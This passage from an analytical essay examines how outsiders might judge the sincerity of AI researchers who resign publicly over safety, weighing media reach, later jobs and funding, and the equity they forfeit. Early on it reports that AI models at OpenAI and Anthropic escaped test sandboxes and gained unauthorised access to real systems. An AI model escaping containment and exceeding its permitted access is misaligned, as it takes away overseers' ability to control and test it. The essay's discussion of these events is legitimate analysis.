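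Coxon's posts drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike had led a research team and Coxon was a 27-year-old little known outside the industry. There is no comparable figure for the departure of Hinton, the most eminent of the five, but people were still citing it years later, a kind of influence that view counts don't measure.

The message does not obviously explain the difference either. Leike complained about one company's priorities, while Coxon warned that everyone might die, so Lichtenberg goes too far in calling their posts nearly identical. Lambert thinks the fear helped, because a frightening story is simple and hard to ignore. But Sharma had also written that the world was in peril, and he reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience. Gizmodo noted that Robert Wright, a veteran magazine journalist, had just published a book on the same subject in a similar tone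 without getting a comparable reaction.

Lichtenberg attributes the reach mainly to timing. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was about five months old and the public was mostly astonished by it. A year later, many people saw the departures of Leike and Sutskever as another episode in OpenAI's boardroom quarrels. By September 2026, a large part of the American public resented the industry because of data centres. Three separate trackers found that opinion on data centres had shifted in February and March from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each main party, had welcomed the industry to their states, but both moved to pause or restrict construction over the summer.

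This account reasonably explains why politicians were ready to respond, but it explains less about the first night. Someone who objects to a higher electricity bill may not fear extinction, and Lichtenberg offers no evidence that the people who spread Coxon's posts also opposed data centres. Sharma's letter also appeared just as opinion was turning, but it did not spread widely.

Coxon, by contrast, told Wired that the attention his posts received was "a question of timing", and pointed to recent cases of AI models escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test them. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had escaped and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added safeguards. After that, a warning about losing control of AI was easier to believe. Lambert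 likewise cites the OpenAI incident and the company's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about how fluids move, as reasons people outside the industry had begun to pay attention.

These conditions would have helped anyone who resigned in early September, but they do not explain why one set of posts reached 100 million views overnight instead of 10 million. Chance may have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes two theories of how opinions spread. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. In an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed a claim, assume they know something, and stop relying on their own judgement. Either can start with something trivial, such as which accounts shared a post first.

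A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't indicate whether he was right. The ten-millionth person to share his posts had probably not examined the claim independently. If Lambert's guess about the group chats is correct, Coxon's allies may have made a cascade more likely by supplying the first few influential accounts. Any advocacy group could try the same for the next resignation, though it might not work.

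### What a researcher can expect beforehand

Coxon could hardly have expected the 169 million views that some outsiders treat as a reward for his resignation. In August 2026 the nearest precedents on X were Leike's 6.1 million views and Sharma's 1 million, an average of about 3.6 million. Suppose Coxon thought his posts would probably get 3 million views but had a 2% chance of getting 150 million. His expected audience would have been 0.98 × 3 million + 0.02 × 150 million, or about 6 million, which is roughly what Leike received. The prospect of attention would then give outsiders about as much reason to doubt Coxon's sincerity as Leike's, even though Coxon got about 28 times as many views.

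Coxon could count on some attention, because an article in a national newspaper was close to certain once the Wall Street Journal had agreed to take the story. He could also expect sympathy from some colleagues, since he wrote that the people building AI shared his fears, and Lambert agrees that a substantial group of them do. He could predict the loss of his unvested Anthropic shares far more accurately than the size of his audience. An outsider estimating his net loss should subtract whatever the article and the sympathy were worth to him.

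Most researchers would probably not resign for a 2% chance of becoming famous, but a few might, especially if they already wanted to change jobs and had little to lose. These few are the reward-seekers in the toy model. Unpredictable attention therefore protects the evidence only if such people are rare or are realistic about their chance of fame.

Famous cases make it harder to form realistic expectations. Axios's article on Coxon mentioned that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, but did not name them. Someone who judges their own prospects by Hinton, Leike and Coxon overlooks the people who announced their reasons and reached almost nobody.

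Coxon's experience also changes what the next researcher can expect. Including his figure raises the average for the three counted cases from 3.6 million views to about 59 million. The median is only Leike's 6.1 million, so a cautious person would revise their expectations far less than someone impressed by the average. Many people would also value a second hundred million views less than the first few million. If each tenfold increase in audience is worth the same amount to someone, the appropriate average is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n figures), which rises from about 2.5 million to about 10 million, a fourfold increase instead of a sixteenfold one.

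The attention Coxon's resignation received should therefore count for little against him, but somewhat more against people who resign after him, because they know what happened. How much more depends on whether they could expect similar attention. If a second researcher issued the same warning a month later, journalists would need a new reason to put it on the front page. A disclosed document or an account of a specific decision would give them one. If editors do become harder to impress, people who want attention might reveal more when they resign, but they could just as well make more alarming forecasts.

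Researchers can also choose when to leave. Sandbox escapes were making headlines in the summer of 2026, so a researcher who wanted an audience had good reason to resign soon afterwards. But the same incidents would have alarmed a sincere researcher, and Coxon told Axios that they had made the danger evident. An outsider should therefore expect resignations soon after a well-publicised incident whichever motive researchers have.

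### Whether the attention is welcome

A view count includes people who disliked or laughed at what they read. Gizmodo called Coxon a "Doomlord" in its headline, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting". He objected to the label in his first interviews, telling TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", given what the companies' own chief executives had said, and telling Axios that talk of doom was "kind of silly". Other people attacked him more personally. Even friendly coverage tended to repeat his line about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, and gave less attention to his argument about competitive pressure, which Gizmodo considered the real point.

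For a person who resigned to spread a warning, the attention may be worth the discomfort. Coxon's concerns reached the Senate within two days, which years of work inside a company might not have achieved. He would probably count that as a success even if he hated being recognised. Attention to the warning would mainly reward people who believe it. It would not make resigning more attractive to a contented researcher, who has no warning to spread, so it does little to weaken the signal. Personal fame is different, because a contented researcher could enjoy it too.

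How much a person gains from media attention also depends on how well known they already were. Hinton was one of the best-known scientists in his field when he left Google, and another interview can have done little for his reputation. Coxon went from obscurity to a Wikipedia article in a day, and Gizmodo wrote that he would almost certainly have more career choices than the week before. Junior researchers therefore have the most fame to gain from a public exit, and it is more plausible that they left for the attention than that Hinton did. They are also less able to judge how a national newspaper will treat them, and may have nobody to advise them unless a publicist or an advocacy group helps.

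This kind of fame is hard to undo. A researcher who regrets a remark to colleagues can correct it the next day, but Coxon's forecasts are now on record with a very large audience. In one, he told Ramkumar that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027. A quiet 2027 would not strictly prove him wrong, since he said only that this could happen, but few of the people who saw his posts are likely to remember that qualification.

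## Standing, jobs and funding after a public exit

A researcher who resigns publicly may be famous for a week or two, but a job or a grant can support them for years. Members of the AI safety community control many of the jobs and much of the money they might want next. Rewarding people for criticising a company offsets some of what they lose by leaving publicly. Offering the same jobs and grants to anyone with the right skills also makes it easier to leave, but doesn't give anyone a reason to accuse the company on the way out.

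### Who decides

Standing in the community depends partly on its forums. LessWrong users vote on posts and comments, and votes from users with a good record there count for more, so established members have more influence over whose opinions are respected.

Organisations can then use a person's standing. Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, publishes a recommendation from Kokotajlo on its website. It credits him there with *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast that he and his colleagues released in April 2025, and does not mention his resignation from OpenAI.

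His public exit probably did more for an earlier honour. TIME put him on its 2024 list of influential people in AI five months after he left OpenAI and seven months before *AI 2027* appeared. Editors choose such lists, and a dramatic departure gives them a story to tell. By then he had also helped organise an open letter demanding a right to warn the public about AI risks, and had written a forecast in 2021 that many readers thought had held up well. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit he now directs, mentions that forecast, his departure and the TIME profile together in his biography.

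Legislators choose witnesses who have inside knowledge and will discuss it publicly, so an invitation to testify depends on speaking out, though not on announcing anything on the day of the resignation. William Saunders left OpenAI's superalignment team in February 2024, began to criticise the company publicly only some months later, and testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September.

A resignation can still lead to an invitation long afterwards. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal website Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed why Brundage had left OpenAI eighteen months earlier, although they were mainly interested in his current work.

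METR, which tests how capable and dangerous frontier models are, needs people who can do technical research, and a moving resignation letter does not make up for lacking that skill.

Someone who wants to start an organisation needs donors instead. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it usually finds projects through its own research rather than applications. A well-publicised resignation could help a founder because Coefficient Giving's staff must already know of a person to consider them.

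The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, takes applications. Several groups of advisers, called tracks, each recommend how much an applicant should get, and their recommendations can differ widely. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the Main track recommended $1.53 million for Kokotajlo's non-profit, the Freedom track $361,000 and the Fairness track nothing. Applicants do not need to be famous to reach this stage, but they do need a small preliminary grant. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* reports that more than 95% of the applications the fund evaluated in past rounds received one. The fund planned to give away $14–28 million in its main round in 2026.

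Individuals can apply for smaller sums from EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, whose full-time staff decide which applications to fund. It typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to a person or a new project, enough for a former researcher to write independently for some months.

The *Bulletin* also lists among the funders the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the non-profit's programme on resilience to AI, and a researcher planning to denounce OpenAI would probably not count on its support.

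### What some of them did next

| Person | Left | What followed | Disclosed funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | AI Futures Project, formed October 2024; *AI 2027*, April 2025 | About $4.5 million announced in September 2025 |
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, May 2024 | Not applicable (employee) |
| Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Co-founded AVERI in 2025; public launch January 2026 | $7.5 million by January 2026 |
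| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, August 2026 | METR, September 2026 | Not applicable (employee) |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Job at METR, which he announced in September 2026 | Not applicable (employee) |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | No new post known | None known |

Tax data on Siviq show that Kokotajlo's organisation started with nothing, spent about $226,000 in the first period it reported, and ended that period with net assets of $534,093, so it had raised roughly $760,000. Pay and benefits for the entire staff made up $184,661 of the spending. Much larger sums came after *AI 2027*. Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, a fundraising page, reported in September 2025 that the project had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors.

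The fund also offered to match the next $500,000 in donations, which may explain why its Main and Freedom tracks together recommended about $450,000 more than the project reported receiving. The project reports that most of its funding comes from this fund and one major individual donor, so its survival depends heavily on a few people's opinion of Kokotajlo's work.

Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a broader funding base. It wants independent auditors to check AI companies' safety claims, but does not plan to become an auditing firm. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. The goal is equivalent to about $460,000 per staff member per year, including research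 and all other expenses. Such a grant gives a founder a salary and control over their own work rather than a personal payment of millions.

AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving, several wealthy individuals, some current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and an AI insurance company with a commercial interest in audits. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the funding and that five companies, including OpenAI, had offered free use of their models. These rewards hardly come from the critic network alone. An institute that hopes to persuade companies to accept audits also has a reason to keep talking to them.

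Leike went straight from OpenAI to Anthropic, a competitor. His arrival supported Anthropic's claim to be the more careful company, and his accusation against OpenAI probably strengthened that support. But he had also led one of the best-known research teams in the field and worked on safety at DeepMind before that.

Coxon's plans are less settled. According to Gizmodo, he praised *AI 2027* and its sequel, *AI 2040*, to Wired and said he might produce similar "independent commentary". He also mentioned working for an auditor or another outside body that makes companies more transparent. In an interview carried by The Bhutanese, he named the AI Futures Project as an inspiration. On 17 September, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie* (2026) still introduced him only as a former researcher.

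Some people who leave want nothing the community offers. Sharma wrote in his resignation letter that he hoped to take a poetry degree. A grant for AI research would be little use to him, so the prospect of one poorly explains why he left.

### Do the rewards follow criticism or expertise?

Benton's new job is easier than most to separate from his public accusation. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* on 11 September that he had left two weeks earlier and would soon join METR. He was already a former employee when he backed Coxon's account, although news reports counted him among Anthropic's researchers. He had planned to explain his decision at some point, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to say more right away. METR could not have offered him the job as a reward for an essay he had not yet published. Its managers may have known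 and shared his opinions, but they could have learned them without a public exit.

Engels also had good prospects before he issued a warning. He left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team about three weeks before he posted on X that the chance of AI causing enormous harm within five years was alarmingly high. He had enjoyed the job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Neither company had any reason to reward an attack on the industry, so the offers must reflect demand for his skills. Turning them down makes his alarm more credible.

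METR, which hired both men, still makes it easier to leave a frontier company. A worried researcher who can move there loses less by leaving than one who has nowhere to go, even if METR hires on skill alone. However, a researcher who leaves quietly can take the same job. The job also appeals less to someone who is content at the company and would rather build models than look for their dangers. Such a job therefore mostly helps people who are already concerned, and does little to encourage anyone to make accusations they do not believe.

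The careers of people who left without criticism suggest the same conclusion. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, became the scientific lead for its alignment work after Leike resigned. When he also moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he said that OpenAI had not failed to support alignment research. Anthropic thus hired two senior people from OpenAI within about three months: Leike, who had attacked the company's priorities, and Schulman, who had defended it.

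Paul Christiano, who had run a language model alignment team at OpenAI, left in 2021 without making a public accusation. He founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began, and in 2024 the US government appointed him head of safety at its AI Safety Institute. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion within months of his departure. The money came from investors seeking a profit, so it isn't comparable with a charitable grant, but it shows that an eminent researcher can leave on good terms and do very well.

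These comparisons are more informative about people at the top of the field, who would have found jobs or funding anyway, than about junior researchers. For a junior researcher, a public exit might make the difference between obscurity and a choice of jobs.

Brundage's parting statement was far milder than Kokotajlo's, but Brundage's organisation, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million by its launch, while Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project had about $5.2 million in known funding up to September 2025. This comparison does not support the idea that donors reward harsher accusations, though it is only weak evidence because the two organisations do different work and raised money at different times.

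Organisations with no connection to a resignation can also raise far more. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that measures trends in AI, lists on its *Support us* page a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is more than AVERI and the AI Futures Project had together disclosed, probably because Epoch AI is older and has a longer record of research.

Funding may also be getting easier for everyone to find. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* predicts that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it. If so, a capable founder would depend less on a famous resignation to raise money in 2026 than in 2024.

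Kokotajlo is the strongest example of a public exit that helped someone's later career. Most of the known funding came after *AI 2027*, whose website attracted about a million visitors. He shared credit for it with colleagues who were not known for leaving an AI company, but journalists had more reason to cover the forecast because it came partly from a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to promise silence. His departure probably won him readers, and the quality of the forecast then persuaded donors that he deserved support.

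He now has a forecaster's reputation to protect. By November 2025 he had publicly moved his median estimate for AGI's arrival into the 2030s, later than in the scenario that made him famous.

Coxon has less of a record to rely on. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). He was a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models, and co-wrote research on how neural networks work internally. But Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he moved from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned.

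An auditor might well want someone who knows how companies train their largest models, and could have hired Coxon even if he had left quietly. But independent commentary requires an audience, which Coxon now has and someone with the same CV who left quietly would not. If he makes a living from commentary, lab defenders will have a good example of a career that depended on a public exit, though it would not show that he resigned to get it.

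### The people missing from the table

The table exaggerates how well leavers do, because people who found prominent jobs are easier to trace than people who found none. Suppose ten researchers denounce their employers, four get jobs that journalists write about, and the other six get no coverage. A list compiled from news reports would contain only the four and make success look certain. Even recent cases differ in how much is known. Kanchwala reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) that Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind at about the same time as Engels and warned that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research, but Engels's new job attracted more notice.

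The comparison with quiet leavers is also skewed toward prominent people. Schulman and Sutskever were famous before they left, so people noticed where they went. A less prominent researcher who left quietly might now be teaching, working at a bank or unable to find a job, and no newspaper would report it.

A fairer test would start with everyone who left a particular team in the same period and follow them all for a year or two. OpenAI's AGI safety staff would be a reasonable group to start with. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, about 14 of roughly 30 had left by August 2024, and most had made no public accusation.

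Even a complete record of that group might not show whether public criticism affects job prospects. If four of the 14 had criticised OpenAI publicly and all four found good posts, compared with eight of the ten who had left quietly, public critics would appear to have an advantage. But if criticism made no difference and 12 of the 14 were going to find good posts anyway, there would still be about a 49% chance that all four critics were among those 12 (C(12,4)/C(14,4) = 495/1001). The test would need leavers from several companies, and someone would have to judge which posts were comparable.

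A study with a larger sample would still have to account for differences in ability. Well-qualified researchers may be more willing to resign publicly because they know they can find other work. They would then do better than people who left quietly, even if every employer ignored the criticism. Matching people by seniority and publications would help, but it would not account for savings, friendships and many other things that affect how secure a person feels.

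### Pressure to stay

The community also gives people reasons not to leave. A job at a frontier company offers access to the most capable models, and many members believe that safety research has more effect there than anywhere else. Benton describes colleagues who think that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may contribute to enormous harm if they continue. Someone whose peers accept the first point may have to justify giving up influence by leaving.

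80,000 Hours, a career advice charity with roots in effective altruism, has long advertised safety jobs at frontier AI companies. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, argued on the community's forums that it should stop listing jobs at OpenAI. The charity kept listing the OpenAI jobs it thought could reduce the danger from AI. Such advice is one reason many people in the community regard joining or staying at a frontier company as admirable, whatever they think of its leaders.

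People also move from the community's funders to AI companies. Joe Carlsmith announced such a move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He planned to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he acknowledged that the shares might still distort his incentives. A commenter asked why he was comfortable accepting shares when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe. So joining a company can also lose a person some approval, at least among forum readers who worry about conflicts of interest.

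AI companies and independent organisations compete for the same people. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that the companies they would audit often tempt them away with lucrative offers. A non-profit that hires a critic may simply be one of the few places offering work that interests them, even if it pays less than their old job.

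Access to the newest models may be becoming a weaker reason for researchers to stay at Anthropic. By September 2026 the company had promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models at the same level as its own employees, according to IT之家. If the company keeps that promise, a researcher could leave for an evaluator and still examine the newest systems. People who want to keep working on AI safety would then give up less by leaving, whether or not they criticised Anthropic on their way out.

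How much this affects the evidence depends on whose approval the researcher values, so it helps outsiders to know what the researcher's friends in the community thought of the decision. A researcher who resigned publicly risked their good opinion if most of them had urged staying, but could expect their congratulations if they already condemned the company.

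## Pay and equity given up by leaving

Frontier AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, which can be worth far more than the salary. A single figure for what someone gave up by leaving may therefore combine money they already owned with money they could have earned only by staying.

### What a leaver keeps and loses

Employees who leave normally keep their vested shares. Those shares are a cost of leaving only if the company can take them back from someone who refuses to promise silence.

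| Sum | Quiet exit, exit papers signed | Public exit, papers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares under ordinary terms | Kept | Kept |
| Vested shares that the exit papers tie to silence | Kept | At risk |
| Unvested shares | Lost | Lost |
| Future pay | Lost, less pay in the next job | Lost, less pay in the next job |

Only the vested shares tied to silence depend on whether the researcher speaks. Unvested shares are a form of future pay, because the employee has to keep working to receive them, so an estimate of the total loss should count them only once.

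Someone who keeps their shares after leaving may still be unable to sell them. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a company selling training data. He had about $700,000 in shares that he could not legally sell until OpenAI went public and a further waiting period passed. He nevertheless said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and that their value could plausibly halve, a fall that would cost him about $350,000.

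Ho left for commercial reasons, but a safety critic who keeps shares is in a similar position and loses money if their warning frightens investors. For most people this is a weak reason to stay quiet. If a warning lowered the share price by 1%, someone with Ho's holding would lose $7,000 and someone with $20 million in shares would lose $200,000.

### Kokotajlo's vested shares

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

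Kokotajlo had left in April without signing. He told the New York Times in June that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and that he had been prepared to forfeit all of it. On LessWrong he estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures use the same valuation, the family had at most about $300,000 in other wealth.

After the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo no longer had to fear losing his. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most of those who had already agreed to one.

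His refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, because the relevant cost is what he expected to lose when he refused. In April the written terms threatened his shares, and OpenAI had made no public promise not to enforce them. Even if he had put the chance of enforcement at only 50%, his expected loss would have been $850,000. The public did not yet know about the terms, so he would have been taking a large gamble with his family's savings if he had refused because he foresaw a scandal and guessed OpenAI would back down.

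The choice of whether to sign also distinguished worried leavers from contented ones better than most resignations do. Someone who thought well of OpenAI would have given up very little by promising not to criticise it, and would presumably have signed to keep $1.7 million. Refusing made sense mainly for someone who expected to have criticisms or who objected to such contracts on principle, which is close to the condition in Spence's model for a signal to be informative.

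People who leave under OpenAI's revised exit agreements can criticise the company without risking their vested shares, so their criticism is weaker evidence of conviction than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. But outsiders can learn more from their silence than from that of someone who left in 2023, who may have kept quiet to protect their shares.

### Coxon's unvested shares

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He was answering a common suspicion that AI companies and their staff exaggerate the technology's dangers to make their products seem more powerful.

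Some coverage makes Coxon's time at Anthropic look much longer. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. If he spent four months at Anthropic, he spent about two years and eight months at OpenAI. Fortune ran the story under a headline about three years of working "at the lab", so someone who read only the headline could assume that much of his Anthropic equity had already vested.

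The OpenAI shares he still holds complicate his claim to have nothing to gain, because attacking Anthropic alone might have helped OpenAI. But he accused both companies, and he wants governments to slow the whole industry down, which would probably make his remaining shares less valuable. The shares therefore gave him a financial reason to keep quiet, or at least not to accuse OpenAI.

Axios did not give a value for the grant he forfeited. If it was worth $4 million and would have vested evenly over four years, with nothing vesting before six months, he would have received an eighth of it, or $500,000, by staying two more months. The other $3.5 million would have taken another three and a half years to vest, so he would have forfeited it whether he left in September or November.

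The $500,000 is the more telling figure because Coxon could have had both the money and the publicity. Both companies were already preparing to sell shares to the public when he resigned. A researcher who mainly wanted attention could have waited until early November, collected the first shares and issued the same warning just before the listing. He would have risked losing the news interest that followed the summer's sandbox escapes, but it is hard to see why a calculating person would give up so much money to avoid that risk. Leaving early made him more credible, as Forlini's reaction shows, and someone planning a career as a critic might value that, but $500,000 is still a lot to give up for it.

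How much future pay he gives up depends on what he does next. The Next Web reported that he was leaving the industry altogether. If he stays out, he gives up far more than Leike, who moved directly to another frontier company. But he is free to change his mind and return later.

On 9 November, at about the time his first shares would have vested, Coxon discussed AI with the political scientist Rob Reich at Stanford before an audience of about 200. "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind," he said, according to Grayson (2026) in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. If he had hoped that resigning would change what the companies do, he had by then given up the money without seeing much of that change.

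He also argued at Stanford that the companies want to go as fast as possible for financial reasons, and talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of employees. If he is right, the companies fear losing many researchers at once, and large unvested grants help them keep people who might otherwise leave.

### The scale of Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them to investors at $83 each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, estimated that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held a total of $232 billion, or about $44 million each. Few hold close to that average, and employees would lose much of the total by leaving.

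EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that employees held options on about 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units covering another 1.03 billion. An option lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has worked long enough. At $83 each, these 2.8 billion shares are worth $232.5 billion, before tax and before the $5.2 billion that employees would have to pay to use their options.

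None of the restricted stock units in that total had met its service condition by the day of the listing. At $83 a share, they were worth about $85 billion, or 37% of the pool, and an employee who left that day would normally have lost their units. Some of the options may also have been unvested, but the calculation omits any shares that employees already owned.

The seven founders do little to raise the average. Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each had a stake of between 231 million and 244 million shares, only a small part of it in options and restricted stock units. Fore put each founder's stake at about $19.9 billion, or $139 billion for all seven. Most of that appears to be ordinary shares, which the $232 billion excludes. Even if all seven received the same grants as Dario and Daniela Amodei, and every grant Gerut mentions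 is counted separately, the founders would account for less than 2% of the employee pool.

Early employees raise the $44 million average far more. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites estimates that nearly every employee holds more than $1 million, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. Fore's figure for the richest group is at least 400. If 2,800 of the 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, the median employee is near the bottom of that group, so a typical holding is probably much closer to $10 million than to $44 million.

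Even these estimates are uncertain, because Anthropic's prospectus gives totals, not individual holdings. Cameron also describes the listing as enriching former as well as current employees. If former employees own some of the options, dividing the whole pool by the current staff overstates the average. The $44 million figure is an especially poor guide for someone who joined in spring 2026, as Coxon did. The company was already very valuable by then, so a new recruit probably received far fewer shares than someone hired in 2022.

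### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a researcher is deciding whether to stay at a frontier company for four more years or move to a safety non-profit. The company pays a salary of $400,000, and $1 million of shares vest each year. The non-profit pays $200,000. The share figure is close to the rate at which Ho built up his holding, if he received $700,000 over eight months. The company salary is well below the $654,167 that each of the Amodeis received in 2025.

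Over four years, the researcher would receive $5.6 million by staying and $0.8 million by moving, a difference of $4.8 million before tax. The difference depends heavily on what the researcher expects.

| What the researcher expects | Loss from moving, over four years |
|---|---|
| Share price stays the same | $4.8 million |
| Share price halves | $2.8 million |
| Share price doubles | $8.8 million |
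| Would have moved to the non-profit after one more year anyway | $1.2 million |
| A 30% chance each year that AI makes money worthless to them | $2.1 million |
| Moves to a rival company that matches the pay | About zero |

At these levels of pay, money from the AI safety community covers little of the loss. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund typically gives at most $150,000, or about 3% of the $4.8 million loss. The example already counts the non-profit salary, so admiration, influence and the satisfaction of the new work would have to be worth $1.2 million a year to make up the rest. Some people may value them that highly, but a researcher mainly interested in money would do better to stay.

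The row about AI making money worthless is for a researcher who fears a catastrophe. They see a 70% chance that pay at the end of the first year will be useful to them, a 49% chance for pay at the end of the second, and so on. Four years of extra pay are then worth only about as much as 1.8 years of extra pay that is certain to be useful. By their own estimate, this researcher gives up less than half as much as a colleague who expects life to go on as usual.

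People who fear catastrophe therefore give up less, by their own estimate, when they resign, and this helps outsiders distinguish them from people who only claim to fear it. A researcher who says that AI may kill everyone by 2030 may have other reasons to stay until their shares vest in 2029, but a colleague who makes the same forecast and gives up the shares is acting more consistently with it. Outsiders still learn little about the particular employer from such a resignation.

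The cost is higher for the many researchers who think that advanced AI will make its owners extraordinarily rich if it goes well. They might expect their shares to at least double, and could lose $8.8 million or more by moving. Coxon told the Stanford audience that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at the frontier companies before AI improved itself without them. Someone who believes this might heavily discount four years of salary, because the job may not last that long, but still expect the shares to be worth a fortune.

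The choice is harder for a researcher who planned to give the money away. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, although Gerut notes that the pledges are not legally binding. For an employee with a similar intention, $4.8 million could pay a safety researcher's salary at a non-profit for 24 years. They may believe that the company is dangerous and still conclude that they would do more good by staying and donating. In that case, the fact that they stayed would be poor evidence that they trust the company.

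### Wealth already banked

The same loss matters less to someone who is already rich. Suppose two researchers face the $4.8 million loss in the example, one with $500,000 in savings and the other with $20 million. Ignoring tax and spending, the first would have $6.1 million after four years by staying or $1.3 million by leaving, a loss of 79%. The second would have $25.6 million or $20.8 million, a loss of 19%.

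If each doubling of a person's wealth improves their life by the same amount, as is commonly assumed, the loss is more than seven times as serious for the researcher with modest savings. An outsider who knew only that both had given up $4.8 million would see the two resignations as equal sacrifices, even though the wealthier researcher could live comfortably for the rest of their life without another salary.

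The listing put many more people in that position. According to Fore, Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. At the offer price, someone with $10 million in eligible shares could raise $1 million on the first day and $4.5 million in total. Before tax, $4.5 million is more than 22 years of the non-profit salary in the example.

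The effect differs between early and recent employees. An early employee with $100 million in vested shares can afford to resign, and a few million more would barely change how they live. A recent recruit's wealth may come from a grant that has not yet vested, and the higher share price means they would lose more by leaving. Since the listing, an accusation from a recent recruit has therefore been stronger evidence of conviction than the same accusation from one of the company's first hundred employees.

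Early employees who stay at Anthropic do not need the money, so their decision to stay is better evidence than a newcomer's that they approve of the company, or at least think they can do some good there. They have also had longer to watch how its leaders behave under pressure. Outsiders who hear only from dissatisfied newcomers may be missing the opinion of the people who could most easily afford to leave.

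### Leaving after the shares vest

Researchers can give up less money by waiting to resign until their stock vests. Axios presumes that the researchers who resigned over safety before Coxon, particularly those from Google, left after theirs had vested.

A researcher who waits for a payment before leaving may still be sincere. Someone who plans to spend two years criticising the industry without a salary needs savings, and the shares can provide them. But waiting suggests that the researcher did not think the danger so urgent, or their own part in it so wrong, that they had to leave immediately. A person who says that every month of work at the company adds to the risk of human extinction should be able to explain why they stayed six more months.

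Outsiders can also read too much into a departure that comes soon after shares vest. The Amodeis' restricted stock units vest quarterly, and if other employees' shares follow the same timetable, about 15% of departures would fall within two weeks after a vesting date by chance (14 days out of 91). If shares vested monthly, nearly half would. The timing is informative mainly when a departure follows an event that involves an unusually large sum, such as a first vesting date or the first chance to sell.

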